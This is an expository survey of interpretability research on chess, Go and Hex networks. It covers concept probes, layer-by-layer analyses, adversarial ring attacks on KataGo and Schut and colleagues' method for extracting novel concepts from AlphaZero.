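Early human players nearly always opened by advancing the king's pawn two squares, and later generations gradually added alternatives. AlphaZero started with every first move equally likely and narrowed its choices during training. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the human records come mostly from fairly strong players, while AlphaZero's include its games as a beginner. AlphaZero's training games also contain deliberate randomness, which makes its move choices more varied.

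AlphaZero learned good openings suddenly. At the start of training, it gave four standard replies to the king's pawn opening a combined probability of 20%, the same as chance. Between about 25,000 and 60,000 training steps, that rose to 80%. Many concepts became readable in the network around the same time, and the researchers suggest that it needed a basic grasp of material and mobility before it could recognise a good opening.

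Separate training runs sometimes settled on different moves. In the Ruy Lopez, a popular opening, Black can choose between a knight move called the Berlin defence and a pawn move. Two of four runs gave the Berlin defence a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave the pawn move a probability nearly as high. Human experts long thought the Berlin slightly worse, until Kramnik championed it, and many now consider the two moves equally good. The researchers probed two of the runs and found that concepts developed in much the same way in both, so runs that share concepts may still prefer different moves.

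### Looking without labels

All these probes depended on concepts that people had chosen in advance. McGrath and colleagues also tried non-negative matrix factorisation, which needs no labels. Each layer has 256 activations for every square of the board, none of them below zero. The method looks for a small set of patterns that can be added together in different amounts, but never subtracted, to reproduce the activations of any square as closely as possible. The researchers used 36 patterns for each layer, 720 in all. For each pattern, they coloured the squares of a chessboard according to how much of the pattern each square's activations contained.

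Some of the patterns were easy to interpret. One in the first layer marked squares that the player's pieces could reach by short diagonal moves. Another, in the third layer, seemed to count how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square, which would help calculate exchanges. A third seemed to highlight good moves, including the capture of an undefended queen. The researchers based these interpretations on a sample of positions and note that they need a proper test, ideally one that changes the input and checks whether the pattern responds as expected.

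Most of the patterns in the later layers remained unexplained. They could include concepts that no human has, but thirty-six may also be the wrong number of patterns to look for, or the later layers may no longer store information about each square at the position corresponding to that square. Finding new concepts required a method designed for that purpose, which Schut and colleagues later developed.

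### Human concepts in Hex and Go

Studies of other games suggest that chess is not a special case. In Hex, two players take turns filling cells on a board of hexagons, each trying to connect two opposite edges. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) studied an AlphaZero-style program that plays on a 9-by-9 board. They chose nine concepts that human players teach to newcomers. The simplest is the bridge, in which two pieces have two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one, the player fills the other, so the opponent cannot break the connection.

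For each concept, they generated 2,500 boards, some containing the pattern and others with the same pieces scattered at random. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board in one fixed way, which preserves all the information but destroys the patterns that matter in Hex. They measured how well the network represented each concept by how much more accurate a probe was on the original boards than on the rearranged ones. By this measure, the network represented most of the concepts well.

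Lovering and colleagues also tested whether the program could use the concepts. For each concept, they set up 100 boards on which the opponent was about to win and only the right reply would save the game. By the end of training, the program could use all seven concepts that help a player connect pieces. It began to pass these tests before the probes began to improve, and it passed them with search before the network could pass them alone. The researchers infer that the program first finds a concept through search and the network then learns it, which is expected because the network is trained to predict the search's choices. They acknowledge that a program could pass all these tests just by blocking whatever chain the opponent is about to complete, although the tested program's results differed between concepts.

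Players can use the other two concepts to identify cells they should leave alone. A dead cell, for example, cannot affect the result no matter who fills it. The trained program still wasted moves on such cells in 25% of the tests, and the probes for these concepts were also less accurate. Training rewards the program for winning but not for winning quickly, so once a game is decided, a wasted move doesn't reduce its reward. People and machines may therefore have different concepts simply because they benefit from different distinctions.

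Some of what people know about a game is hard to define with exact rules, such as what Go players call "influence" and "good shape". In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) took their labels from human commentary instead. They collected about 10,000 games in which volunteer reviewers had commented on the moves, then trained probes to predict from a network's activations whether the comment on a position would contain a given word. They used 30 Go terms, with 60 ordinary words for comparison.

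They did this for two networks, one trained to imitate the moves in 228,000 games and the other, ELF OpenGo, trained mainly by reinforcement learning, similarly to AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero. The score is the probability that the probe gives a higher rating to a random position whose comment contains the word than to a random position whose comment does not, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Go term | Meaning | Imitation network | Reinforcement network |
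|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | attack on a corner approach | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Ko | repeating capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Atari | threat to capture | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Cut | move that separates two groups | 0.64 | 0.65 |

The Go terms were significantly easier to predict than the ordinary words. The two networks' scores had a correlation of 0.97, so the terms that were easy to predict from the network trained by imitation were also easy to predict from the one trained by reinforcement.

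Many of the scores are modest, partly because commentary makes noisy labels, since reviewers rarely mention a threat that both players can see. When Tomlin and colleagues used exact rules to detect cuts, walls and similar patterns, the average score rose from about 0.7 to above 0.95. A word can also be predictable for the wrong reason. The ordinary word "opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89, higher than most of the Go terms, probably because reviewers tend to use it when discussing particular situations on the board.

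### When the label is a poor version of the concept

A formula in a chess program is someone's attempt to define a concept, so a poor formula could cause researchers to miss a concept that the network has, as the labels "black" and "white" did in the Othello study.

Stockfish is a possible case. Version 12 added a small neural network for evaluating positions, which made the engine considerably stronger, but version 14.1 still included a hand-written evaluation formula. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) compared the network with the formula on 100,000 positions. Even the best weighted sum of the formula's 13 concepts explained less than half of the variation in the network's evaluations.

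The formula's version of king safety was a particularly poor match for the network's evaluations. On a scale where all the concepts together make up 1, it contributed 0.086 to explaining the formula's own evaluations but only 0.019 to explaining the network's. Yet the network judged attacks on the king well. Where the two disagreed about which side was clearly better, the formula often exaggerated the danger from a rook or queen that could attack the king immediately. Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that the network has found a better way of evaluating king safety.

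This does not show that humans lack the concept, because the comparison was with a formula and not with a person. A grandmaster might also see that the attack leads nowhere. McGrath and colleagues make the same point about their own labels, since no grandmaster judges positions exactly as Stockfish's formula does.

### Readable does not mean used

Stockfish's measure of imbalance, which rewards useful combinations of pieces such as the bishop pair, can be read from AlphaZero's early layers. But when McGrath and colleagues predicted AlphaZero's evaluations from the six broader concepts, imbalance had almost no weight.

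To test whether the network uses a concept, researchers could change that concept in a position and see whether the evaluation changes, but chess concepts are hard to change separately. For example, removing a bishop to break up a bishop pair also changes the material. Researchers could alter the network's activations instead, but that may put it in a state that no real position would produce, and its output might then mean very little.

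In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (2024), Pálsson and Björnsson measured how much a concept matters in another way. They retrained Stockfish's network several times, each time leaving out every position that contained a certain concept. One version, for example, was trained without positions in which only one player had the bishop pair. Each version then played 9,000 games against a normally trained one, and they used its loss in strength as the measure.

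| Concept missing from training | Loss in Elo points |
|---|---|
| Only one player has a queen | 31.6 |
| Only one player has the bishop pair | 21.7 |
| Only one player has two rooks | 11.7 |
| Only one player has two knights | 10.0 |
| Each player has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 |
| Five pawns stand on dark squares | 1.8 |

Pálsson and Björnsson designed the last concept to be useless, and its effect was indistinguishable from zero. Probes detected the bishop pair and the pair of knights almost equally well in the normal network, but losing the bishop pair weakened the network about twice as much. Across all six concepts, the correlation between a linear probe's accuracy and the loss in strength was 0.69. The correlation was 0.83 for the drop in the probe's accuracy after retraining. Six concepts are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, and leaving out positions may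 also have deprived the network of related knowledge.

Linear probes can also miss information that is present. In a separate experiment, Pálsson and Björnsson trained a network to compress a chess position into 32 numbers and then reconstruct it. As training went on, the reconstructions still showed correctly whether White had a queen, so the 32 numbers must have contained that information, but a linear probe became worse at detecting it. A more complex probe, itself a small neural network, detected it much better. However, a complex probe may learn to compute a concept that the original network never represented.

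Even a perfect probe can only detect concepts that researchers have labelled. In AlphaZero, probe accuracy for most of the labelled concepts stopped improving about halfway through the network. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later layers either choose a move or compute features the researchers had not labelled.

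## Do human concepts fade as game-playing networks get stronger?

If Olah's curve is right, human concepts should become harder to find in a network once it plays better than people. The most direct check is to follow one network as it improves, as McGrath and colleagues did with AlphaZero. Their probes did become less accurate at predicting two of Stockfish's scores late in training.

### Two scores that faded in AlphaZero

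As AlphaZero trained, probes predicted Stockfish's threats score, which rates each side's attacks on the other's pieces, more accurately for a while and then less accurately, even though the program was still improving. The material score, which adds up the values of the pieces, became harder to read from the later layers after about 100,000 of the million training steps. AlphaZero was still getting stronger around that time. The version from 128,000 steps won 52 of 100 games against the version from 64,000 steps and lost eight.

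The network may no longer represent these concepts, or it may represent better versions of them. Stockfish's formula for threats is a quick approximation, and the engine relies on its search to determine which threats are real. As a network learns to tell real threats from empty ones, its estimates should diverge from the formula's. A probe trained on the formula would then score lower even though the network evaluated threats more accurately. Pálsson and Björnsson found signs of such an improvement in how Stockfish's own network evaluates king safety.

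The idea that AlphaZero developed a better version of the concept explains the fall less naturally for material, because counting pieces leaves little to improve. Material also still mattered to AlphaZero's evaluations. At 128,000 steps, after the fall had begun, the piece values that best predicted those evaluations were close to the ones beginners learn. The fall affected only the later layers, where the network may already have merged material into an overall judgement of the position. If a player is a rook ahead but about to be checkmated, for example, the last layers need to represent the checkmate but no longer need to represent the extra rook. Probes found a similar pattern for Stockfish's imbalance score, which they could read from early layers but not from the last one.

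Positions where the formula and strong players disagree about threats would help to show whether the network abandoned the human concept or replaced it. If the late network's assessments match the players', it has a better version of the human concept than the formula does. If they match neither, the network has either lost the concept or found something that the players also miss. In any case, McGrath and colleagues single out only two scores from more than 200, which is too few to show a general trend.

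### A fall in accuracy from layer to layer

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) conclude that human concepts give way to "alien" representations in the deeper layers of a chess network, and that this reflects a conflict between playing well and thinking like a person.

Their network is a transformer, the design behind most language models. Ruoss and colleagues trained it in 2024 on Stockfish's evaluations. It has 270 million weights and 18 layers, and it plays without search. It reads the position as a string of text, followed by a candidate move.

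Lomasov and colleagues took their examples from a suite of 1,500 positions that experts had labelled by strategic theme. They chose six themes and trained probes at layers 2, 5, 10 and 15. They also collected 240 positions, 40 for each theme, from Chess960, a variant in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a random order, so memorised openings are useless. Their most accurate kind of probe, trained on standard chess, gave these results:

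| Theme | Accuracy on standard chess | Accuracy on Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |
| Advancing the f, g and h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Advancing the a, b and c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% |

In layers 2 to 5, accuracy was mostly between 70% and 85%. By layer 15, it had typically dropped to between 50% and 65%, where guessing would give about 50%.

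The fall with depth doesn't show whether concepts fade as networks get stronger, because layers 2 and 15 are earlier and later stages of the same network's calculation. The network also may not be superhuman. Lomasov and colleagues give its rating as 2750, which would put a human among the world's best. But *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes such searchless networks as reaching at most human master strength. It notes that online ratings run well above those from face-to-face play, and that nobody has tested these networks in slow games.

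Two of the three kinds of probe use only the activations belonging to the candidate move, which could produce the whole pattern. In the late layers, those activations have to indicate how good the move is, so the network may store information about outposts elsewhere. In the early layers, they may still encode the move itself, so a probe could detect "advancing the a, b and c pawns" from a move such as b2 to b4 alone. Lomasov and colleagues do not report results for the raw input or for an untrained network, either of which would have exposed such a shortcut.

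Their third kind of probe reads the activations for the entire text, and its accuracy also falls with depth. It was the least accurate of the three, at 57% to 67% on standard chess, and probably had too little data. It has about 2,100 adjustable numbers, and the suite contains only 1,500 positions, while McGrath and colleagues used up to 100,000 for each probe. A shortage of data might also explain why probes trained only on Chess960 often did worse on Chess960 than probes trained on standard chess. Lomasov and colleagues suggest instead that Chess960 positions are harder for the network to interpret.

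They also take the lower accuracy on Chess960 as a sign that the network relies on memorised patterns. They put the drop at 10–20%, but their results show drops of 1 to 12 percentage points. A probe trained on standard positions may learn features that accompany a theme only in those positions, so some drop would be likely even if the network had learned the theme perfectly. The network does play Chess960 much worse than standard chess, so what it has learned is probably tied to familiar positions. That would make its concepts narrower than a human expert's, but not alien to humans.

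### What the last layers do

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied how the choice of move develops from layer to layer in a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. They fed the activations after each layer directly to the network's output stage, skipping the remaining layers. This gave them a separate chess player for every layer, and they had these players compete in a tournament without search.

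| Moves read after | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input | 351 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14 (the full network) | 2268 |

More than half of the improvement comes in the last four layers. Until shortly before the end, a layer's ranking of possible moves is almost uncorrelated with the network's final ranking. The player at layer 10 is therefore weak mainly because the network has not yet chosen a move, rather than because its knowledge at that stage is poor.

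Sandmann and colleagues then asked which human concepts each layer's moves favour. They used Stockfish's scores again, including the safety of the player's own king. For each layer, they calculated

Δc = Σ π(m) · [c(after m) − c(before m)]

where the sum runs over all legal moves m, π(m) is the probability that the layer gives to a move, and c is the score. Suppose a layer gives 70% to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 30% to one that reduces it by 10. The result is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10, or 11. Early and middle layers favoured attacking the opponent's king and creating threats. Late layers gave more weight to protecting their own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

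A chess coach would recognise this as growing caution. The balance between familiar concepts shifts, but the concepts don't disappear. But this measure depends only on the moves, so the network may be making cautious moves for reasons that differ from a human player's.

Sometimes the caution makes the network play worse. In many puzzles, a middle layer picks the winning move, but the final output is a different move. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles". The solution involved a sacrifice in 87% of them, and in 68% the network played a quiet move instead. When they altered the activations of layer 13 to reduce the emphasis on the opponent's threats, the network solved 72% of the puzzles.

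The network had found these solutions by looking ahead, not by luck. Jenner and colleagues had shown in 2024 that the same network looks ahead when it solves puzzles. If a puzzle's solution is a move, a reply and a second move, then interfering with the square where the second move will land has an unusually large effect on the network's choice of the first. Sandmann and colleagues found the same effect in the forgotten puzzles. A probe could identify the second move in up to 79% of them, compared with 90% of the puzzles that the network solved. Calculating a line of moves is a human way to play chess, and the network does it even in positions where its final choice doesn't reflect the result. A network can therefore use a concept without its moves showing it.

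### Familiar tactics inside a strong network

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild the game-playing network's activations from a large set of features, using only a few at a time. Unlike a probe, it needs no labels. Researchers then try to work out what each feature represents by looking at the positions in which it is active.

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) applies dictionary learning to a small language model trained on the written moves of 16 million human games. It reports features for a knight on a particular square, a rook attacking a queen, and a pin. Familiar features are unsurprising here, because the model learned from people and was not an exceptional player. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) applies a related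 method to Leela and describes features that resemble piece safety and threats by a rook. But these examples were hand-picked, and a probe that used the features to separate good lines of play from bad ones was right only 58% of the time when it called a line good.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) went further with a newer Leela network that plays at grandmaster level without search. They broke down both main kinds of calculation in each of its 15 layers and wrote exact rules to check their interpretations of some features. In the table, precision is how often the rule holds when the feature is active, and recall is how often the feature is active when the rule holds.

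| Layer (0 to 14) | What the feature marks | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | An opposing knight | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | An opposing piece that a pawn can capture | 97% | 87% |
| 13 | A square where the player's queen or rook could give check | 65% | 75% |
| 14 | The square that the chosen move goes to | 99% | 79% |

Tactical concepts persist at least until the second-to-last layer. The last layer contains features for the chosen move's squares and for whether the position is winning or losing. Lin and colleagues also measured how much the features on each square influence the choice of move. In deeper layers, more of this influence came from the squares where the move starts and ends, and by the last layer those two squares accounted for nearly all of it. We would expect this if late layers are choosing a move, and it could explain why Lomasov and colleagues found less and less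 strategy in those layers.

Lin and colleagues also tested whether the network uses these features. In one position, White's queen can give checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7, because no black piece guards that square. The network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%. One of its features marks squares that an opposing rook defends. When the researchers switched this feature on at h7, as if a rook were guarding the pawn, the probability fell to 9.3%. A human player would also reject the capture if a rook could take the queen.

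In the same position, the network made a mistake that a good player would not make. White has a pawn on g2 that plays no part in the checkmate, but when the researchers switched off the feature marking this pawn, the probability the network gave the winning move rose to 90.6%. They traced the original, lower probability to the network putting too much weight on defence, which fits the caution that Sandmann and colleagues found in an older Leela network.

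These findings make it hard to argue that becoming a strong player makes a network lose human concepts. They don't show what share of the network's concepts are human, because Lin and colleagues checked a selection of features they could already interpret. Some of the features they couldn't interpret may be concepts that people lack, but they could also be reconstruction errors or fragments of familiar concepts.

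### Raising the skill setting

A concept can also seem to fade because the network has started to compute it somewhere else. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) studied Maia-3, a network that imitates human players of any chosen rating. The rating is an input, so Litman could raise it from 700 to 2500 without changing the network's weights.

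Maia-3 has eight layers, each with 16 attention heads, which carry information between squares. Litman switched off each head in turn and measured how much a particular move's score changed. The average depth of the computation is the average layer number of the heads, weighted by the size of each head's effect. If the heads in layer 2 change the score by 3 in total and those in layer 6 by 1, the average depth is (2 × 3 + 6 × 1) / 4, or 3.

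The computation took place deeper in the network at higher ratings. Between ratings of 700 and 2500, the average depth increased by 0.88 layers for knight forks (knight moves that attack the king and queen at once) and by 0.52 to 0.55 layers for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. The computation for quiet moves and blunders also moved deeper, but by less than for knight forks.

One head in layer 2 contributed about the same amount to forks at every rating. Two deeper heads, in layers 5 and 7, contributed four to eight times as much to knight forks at the highest rating as at the lowest. The layer 5 head seems to link valuable pieces to squares from which a knight could fork them. At higher ratings, the network was computing the same human concept with more specialised parts. The layer 2 head's share of the total contribution shrank as a result, which on its own could be mistaken for a sign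 that stronger players care less about forks.

Because the weights stay fixed, Litman's method can vary skill without changing the training or the network size. But the network only imitates people, and Litman tested ratings only up to 2500, so the results cannot show what happens beyond human strength.

### A superhuman player with a faulty concept

A network can play Go far better than any human while its version of a basic human concept is worse than an amateur's. In Go, connected stones of the same colour form a group, and a player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. A group is alive if the opponent cannot capture it, and beginners soon learn to judge this.

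KataGo, the strongest public Go program when researchers tested it, learned mainly by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent specifically to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The opponent loses to amateurs, but it won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, which the researchers estimate is enough for KataGo to play much better than the best humans. The opponent still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

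The adversarial program wins by getting KataGo to build a ring-shaped group, then slowly surrounding and capturing it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Even someone with only a few months' experience might see how to save the group. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy by studying game records, then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server.

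To confirm that the ring itself was the cause, Wang and colleagues took a position from a real game and changed the colour of one stone, which broke the ring. This changed the score by at most one point and did not affect the best moves or the safety of any group. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two boards completely differently.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, added ring positions to its training in December 2022. The original attacker then stopped winning, but after more training it won 47% of games against a version from May 2023. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, each time training an attacker against the improved program. The programs in this table examined about 65,000 positions per move:

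| Defence | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against new attackers | 42% |
| A transformer instead of KataGo's usual type of network | 78% |

All three attackers used ring-shaped groups. Wu had suggested that KataGo's type of network learns to judge groups by a local rule that fails on large ones, but the transformer had the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that plays only against itself may never face such groups.

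Their claim that the programs fail to represent ring shapes may be too strong. Wang and colleagues found that some of KataGo's activations changed sharply when they broke a ring, so the network responds to the ring in some way but evaluates the position incorrectly. Either way, human players know something about the safety of groups that KataGo had not learned, which belongs in H − M, the knowledge that only humans have.

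A probe for whether a group is alive would probably have missed the fault, because rings are rare in ordinary games and the probe could still score very well on ordinary positions. The fault also weakens the optimistic reading of AlphaZero's threats score, which is that its departure from Stockfish's formula is an improvement. KataGo's version of a basic concept contained a serious error, and a similar error could explain AlphaZero's departure.

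### How to separate strength from depth

A clean experiment would vary strength and depth independently. Researchers could take networks with the same number of layers but different amounts of training, and compare them with networks that have different numbers of layers but play equally well. KataGo's developers have already released versions from throughout its training, which could supply some of these networks. Poupart proposes a similar comparison for Leela networks of different depths.

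To test whether human concepts fade as networks get stronger, researchers would have to measure each network's strength without search, because probes examine only the network. A program can be superhuman with search even if its network alone is not. The researchers would also need networks that range in strength from weak to well above the best humans.

Strong human players, rather than a formula, should label the positions. The test should include unusual cases, such as rings in Go, where a rough version of a concept gives the wrong answer. The probes should cover every layer and every square, with an untrained network for comparison. For each concept, the researchers would record the best probe score anywhere in the network and how much the choice of move changes when they alter the concept's activations.

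If greater strength makes human concepts fade, both numbers should be lower in stronger networks of the same depth. If late layers only choose moves, scores should drop near the output in both weak and strong networks, while the best score stays high. If networks improve on human concepts, their judgements should move away from the formula and closer to those of strong players.

At some point a network's judgments might start to differ from those of the strong players too. The researchers could then use a long search to check which judgments were right, for example about whether a threatened piece really is lost. If the network's were usually right, it would have a better concept than the experts, and the positions where they differed would be a good place to look for knowledge that no human has.

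## How were concepts missing from human games extracted from AlphaZero?

Schut and colleagues looked for these concepts by comparing AlphaZero with an earlier version of itself, which required no human labels or expert opinions. In positions where the two versions disagreed, they searched for directions in the network's activations that separate the lines of play AlphaZero's search chose from the ones it rejected. Of the many candidate concepts this produced, they kept only the small fraction that another network could learn from examples and that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games.

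### Choosing positions

The two versions of AlphaZero were 75 Elo points apart, so the stronger one would score about 61% in a match between them. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the study, reports that 1,308 games yielded 3,974 positions where the two networks preferred different moves before any search.

If the networks prefer different moves, the stronger one has probably learned something late in training, which is likely to be more complex than what it learned early, such as piece values. But it may not have learned a new concept. Separate training runs of AlphaZero developed much the same concepts and still came to prefer different replies in the Ruy Lopez opening, so a changed preference may only mean that the network weighs familiar concepts a little differently. What a network learns late may also be something humans already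 know. Even after KataGo became far stronger than any human at Go, it still lost groups that an amateur could have saved.

### Comparing lines of play

Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that motivate a plan. These appear only over several moves, unlike a bishop pair, which is visible in a single position. For each position, they ran AlphaZero's search and took the line it preferred, up to five or ten moves long (counting each player's moves separately), along with lines it had explored and rated lower. For example, a knight might move to a strong square in the preferred line but stay on its starting square in the rejected one. If the network represents well-placed knights as a direction in its activations, the activations should lie further in that direction along the preferred line than along the rejected one.

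AlphaZero may also prefer a line because it avoids something, such as losing a piece. For such plans, the researchers reverse the comparison and look for a direction in which the rejected line scores higher. This only changes the sign of the answer, because a vector that solves one problem solves the other when multiplied by −1. So we can't tell from the vector alone whether a plan works by achieving one thing or by preventing another.

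The search's preference between two about equally good lines may be arbitrary, so the researchers left out pairs with similar values and visit counts. The preprint gives thresholds of 0.20 for the difference in value, on AlphaZero's scale from −1 to +1, and 10% for the difference in visits. The researchers also compared the preferred line with rejected lines that branch off from it a few moves later. Each extra comparison rules out some directions, so the remaining ones are less likely to reflect noise or a mixture of several concepts.

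### Finding the direction

Let z⁺ₜ be the activations of one layer after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ,ⱼ the activations at the same depth in a rejected line that branches off after j moves. Schut and colleagues look for the vector v that solves this problem:

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + |v₃| + …

such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ,ⱼ for every t and every j

The constraints require the preferred line to score at least as high as each rejected line at every step. Minimising the sum of the absolute values of v's entries keeps v sparse, just as the penalty kept McGrath and colleagues' probes sparse. The researchers use this sparsity to meet their requirement that a concept leave out irrelevant information.

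As printed, the problem has a useless solution. If every entry of v is zero, both sides of each inequality are zero, so all the constraints hold and the sum is as small as it can be. The preprint's appendix names the software that solved the problem, CVXPY, but repeats the same inequalities. The researchers must have excluded the zero vector somehow, and the usual way is to require a margin, for example

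v · (z⁺ₜ − z⁻ₜ,ⱼ) ≥ 1

The size of the margin doesn't matter, because doubling it doubles every entry of v and leaves the direction unchanged.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, and v must satisfy two comparisons. The preferred line's activations minus the rejected line's are (2, 1) in the first comparison and (1, −0.5) in the second. If v is (a, b), the constraints are 2a + b ≥ 1 and a − 0.5b ≥ 1. The solution is v = (1, 0), which gives 2 in the first comparison and 1 in the second. The first activation is higher in the preferred line both times. Its weight in v is 1, while the second activation's weight in v is zero because it is higher once and lower once, and so is not a reliable sign of the preferred line.

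Minimising the sum of squares would instead give (0.8, −0.4), which also satisfies both constraints. Its squares add up to 0.8, compared with 1 for (1, 0), but its absolute values add up to 1.2, and it uses both activations where one is enough.

Schut and colleagues first tested their approach on concepts people had already labelled, and it found accurate vectors from little data. Lomasov and colleagues later used similar sparse vectors on a chess transformer, also for labelled concepts. These results show that the mathematics works, but not that a vector found without labels is meaningful.

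A vector that satisfies the inequalities is nearly always easy to find, even if no concept lies behind the plan. One starting position yields at most a few dozen inequalities, while the layer that Schut and colleagues searched most closely has 16,384 activations, so there are far more unknowns than constraints.

Finding a direction that works in many positions is much harder. Poupart trained a probe to tell good lines from bad ones in Leela, and it did little better than guessing. That probe had to cover every kind of good plan at once. Schut and colleagues didn't need any single vector to cover that much, but they still had to show that each one captured something that recurs.

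### Can another network learn it?

For each candidate vector, Schut and colleagues searched for prototypes, which are other positions where the preferred line scores at least as high on that vector as a rejected line at every step. Even a meaningless vector will have some prototypes by chance. If each of five comparisons were a coin toss, it would pass all five in one position out of 32. The actual rate is probably higher, because successive positions in a line are similar.

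To find out whether a set of prototypes had something useful in common, the researchers used them to teach another network. The teacher was the fully trained AlphaZero network, and the student was a checkpoint, a copy saved earlier in training. They chose the latest checkpoint that agreed with the teacher on the best move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They then trained the student on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. For each training position, the loss was

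Σ π_T(m) · log [π_T(m) / π_S(m)]

where the sum runs over the possible moves m, and π_T and π_S are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to each move. If the teacher gives two moves 90% and 10%, a student that gives them 50% each has a loss of 0.37. A student that gives them 80% and 20% has a loss of 0.04.

In the examples that Schut and colleagues present, a student trained for 50 passes through a small set of prototypes agreed with the teacher on unseen prototypes about as often as AlphaZero did after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play training. Students trained by the same teacher on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less.

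The students trained on prototypes also did better on random positions than the students trained on random positions, so at least part of what they learned was general chess skill rather than a particular concept. Testing a student on the prototypes of a concept it had not practised would show how large that part is.

The student in these examples was AlphaZero after 16,000 training steps. At that stage, the AlphaZero that McGrath and colleagues studied had not yet learned most of the human concepts they probed for. If the two training runs are comparable, the student could learn a great deal about king safety, for example, from the prototypes without learning anything new to a grandmaster.

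Schut and colleagues report that this stage removed 97.6% of the candidates, which they attribute to the rule that the student and teacher must agree on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. Presumably, most candidates had no suitable student because even early versions of AlphaZero chose the right moves too often. In that case, the rule mainly removed concepts that AlphaZero learned early, and the figure is weak evidence of how many concepts were hard to teach.

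This test also excludes any concept that no student network could learn, so any machine-only concepts that pass are more likely to be ones humans haven't discovered than ones they can't learn. Schut and colleagues describe the final concepts as "at the frontier of human understanding" because four grandmasters improved after studying examples. The test could not guarantee that people would learn the concepts, since the student network, unlike a person, has the same design as its teacher.

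### Do AlphaZero's games contain more than human games?

A concept that AlphaZero learned late and can teach to an earlier version of itself may still be familiar to people. To estimate what humans know, Schut and colleagues ran positions from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network and compared the activations with those from AlphaZero's own games.

They began by measuring the rank of each set of activations, which is the number of independent directions it contains. For example, the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0) have a rank of 2, because the third is the sum of the others. With 17,184 positions from each source, the ranks were:

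| | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Layer 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Layer 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| Layer 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

Layer 19 is the last layer of the main part of the network, and layer 23 belongs to the part that chooses moves. The rank in layer 19 is 412 higher for AlphaZero's games than for human games, so AlphaZero's games must contain at least 412 independent directions that the human games lack. The human games may also contain directions that AlphaZero's lack. Schut and colleagues treated rank as a rough stand-in for the number of concepts, so they took the differences in rank as evidence that M − H is not empty and searched both layers for new concepts.

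AlphaZero's games might have a higher rank simply because they contain more varied positions. The researchers reply that, at the input, AlphaZero's games have a slightly lower rank than the human games. But rank at the input depends mostly on which pieces appear on which squares, and hardly at all on which pieces appear together. If every kind of piece visits every square in two collections of games, their input ranks could be similar even when their typical arrangements of pieces, which the later layers respond to, are quite different.

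The number of positions could matter too. The researchers used more than 16,384 so that the sample size would not cap the rank of the largest layers, but the ranks might still have risen with more positions, because some rare patterns may not have appeared. Comparing two collections of human games, perhaps from different periods, would show how large a difference can arise when no machine is involved.

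A more basic problem is that both sets of positions pass through AlphaZero's network, so the ranks compare the positions that arise when people and AlphaZero play, rather than what each of them knows. A trap that every grandmaster knows will almost never appear in their games, because nobody falls into it, and it could then look like something humans don't know. Conversely, a human game might reach a position that involves a concept only AlphaZero has. AlphaZero's network would register the concept even if neither player noticed it, so the concept could look like something humans know.

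The network was also trained on games like AlphaZero's, not on games like the grandmasters'. It may therefore distinguish more finely between positions like those in AlphaZero's games, which could raise the rank for those games even if they contained no new ideas. Passing both sets of games through a network trained on human games would help test this. If AlphaZero's games still had the higher rank, the network's training would be a less likely explanation.

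### Filtering for novelty

The novelty filter applies a similar comparison to each concept. Schut and colleagues used a standard technique, singular value decomposition, to extract a list of basic directions from the activations for human games and another from those for AlphaZero's games. They then rebuilt each concept vector as closely as possible from the first k directions on each list. The novelty score is

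error using directions from human games − error using directions from AlphaZero's games

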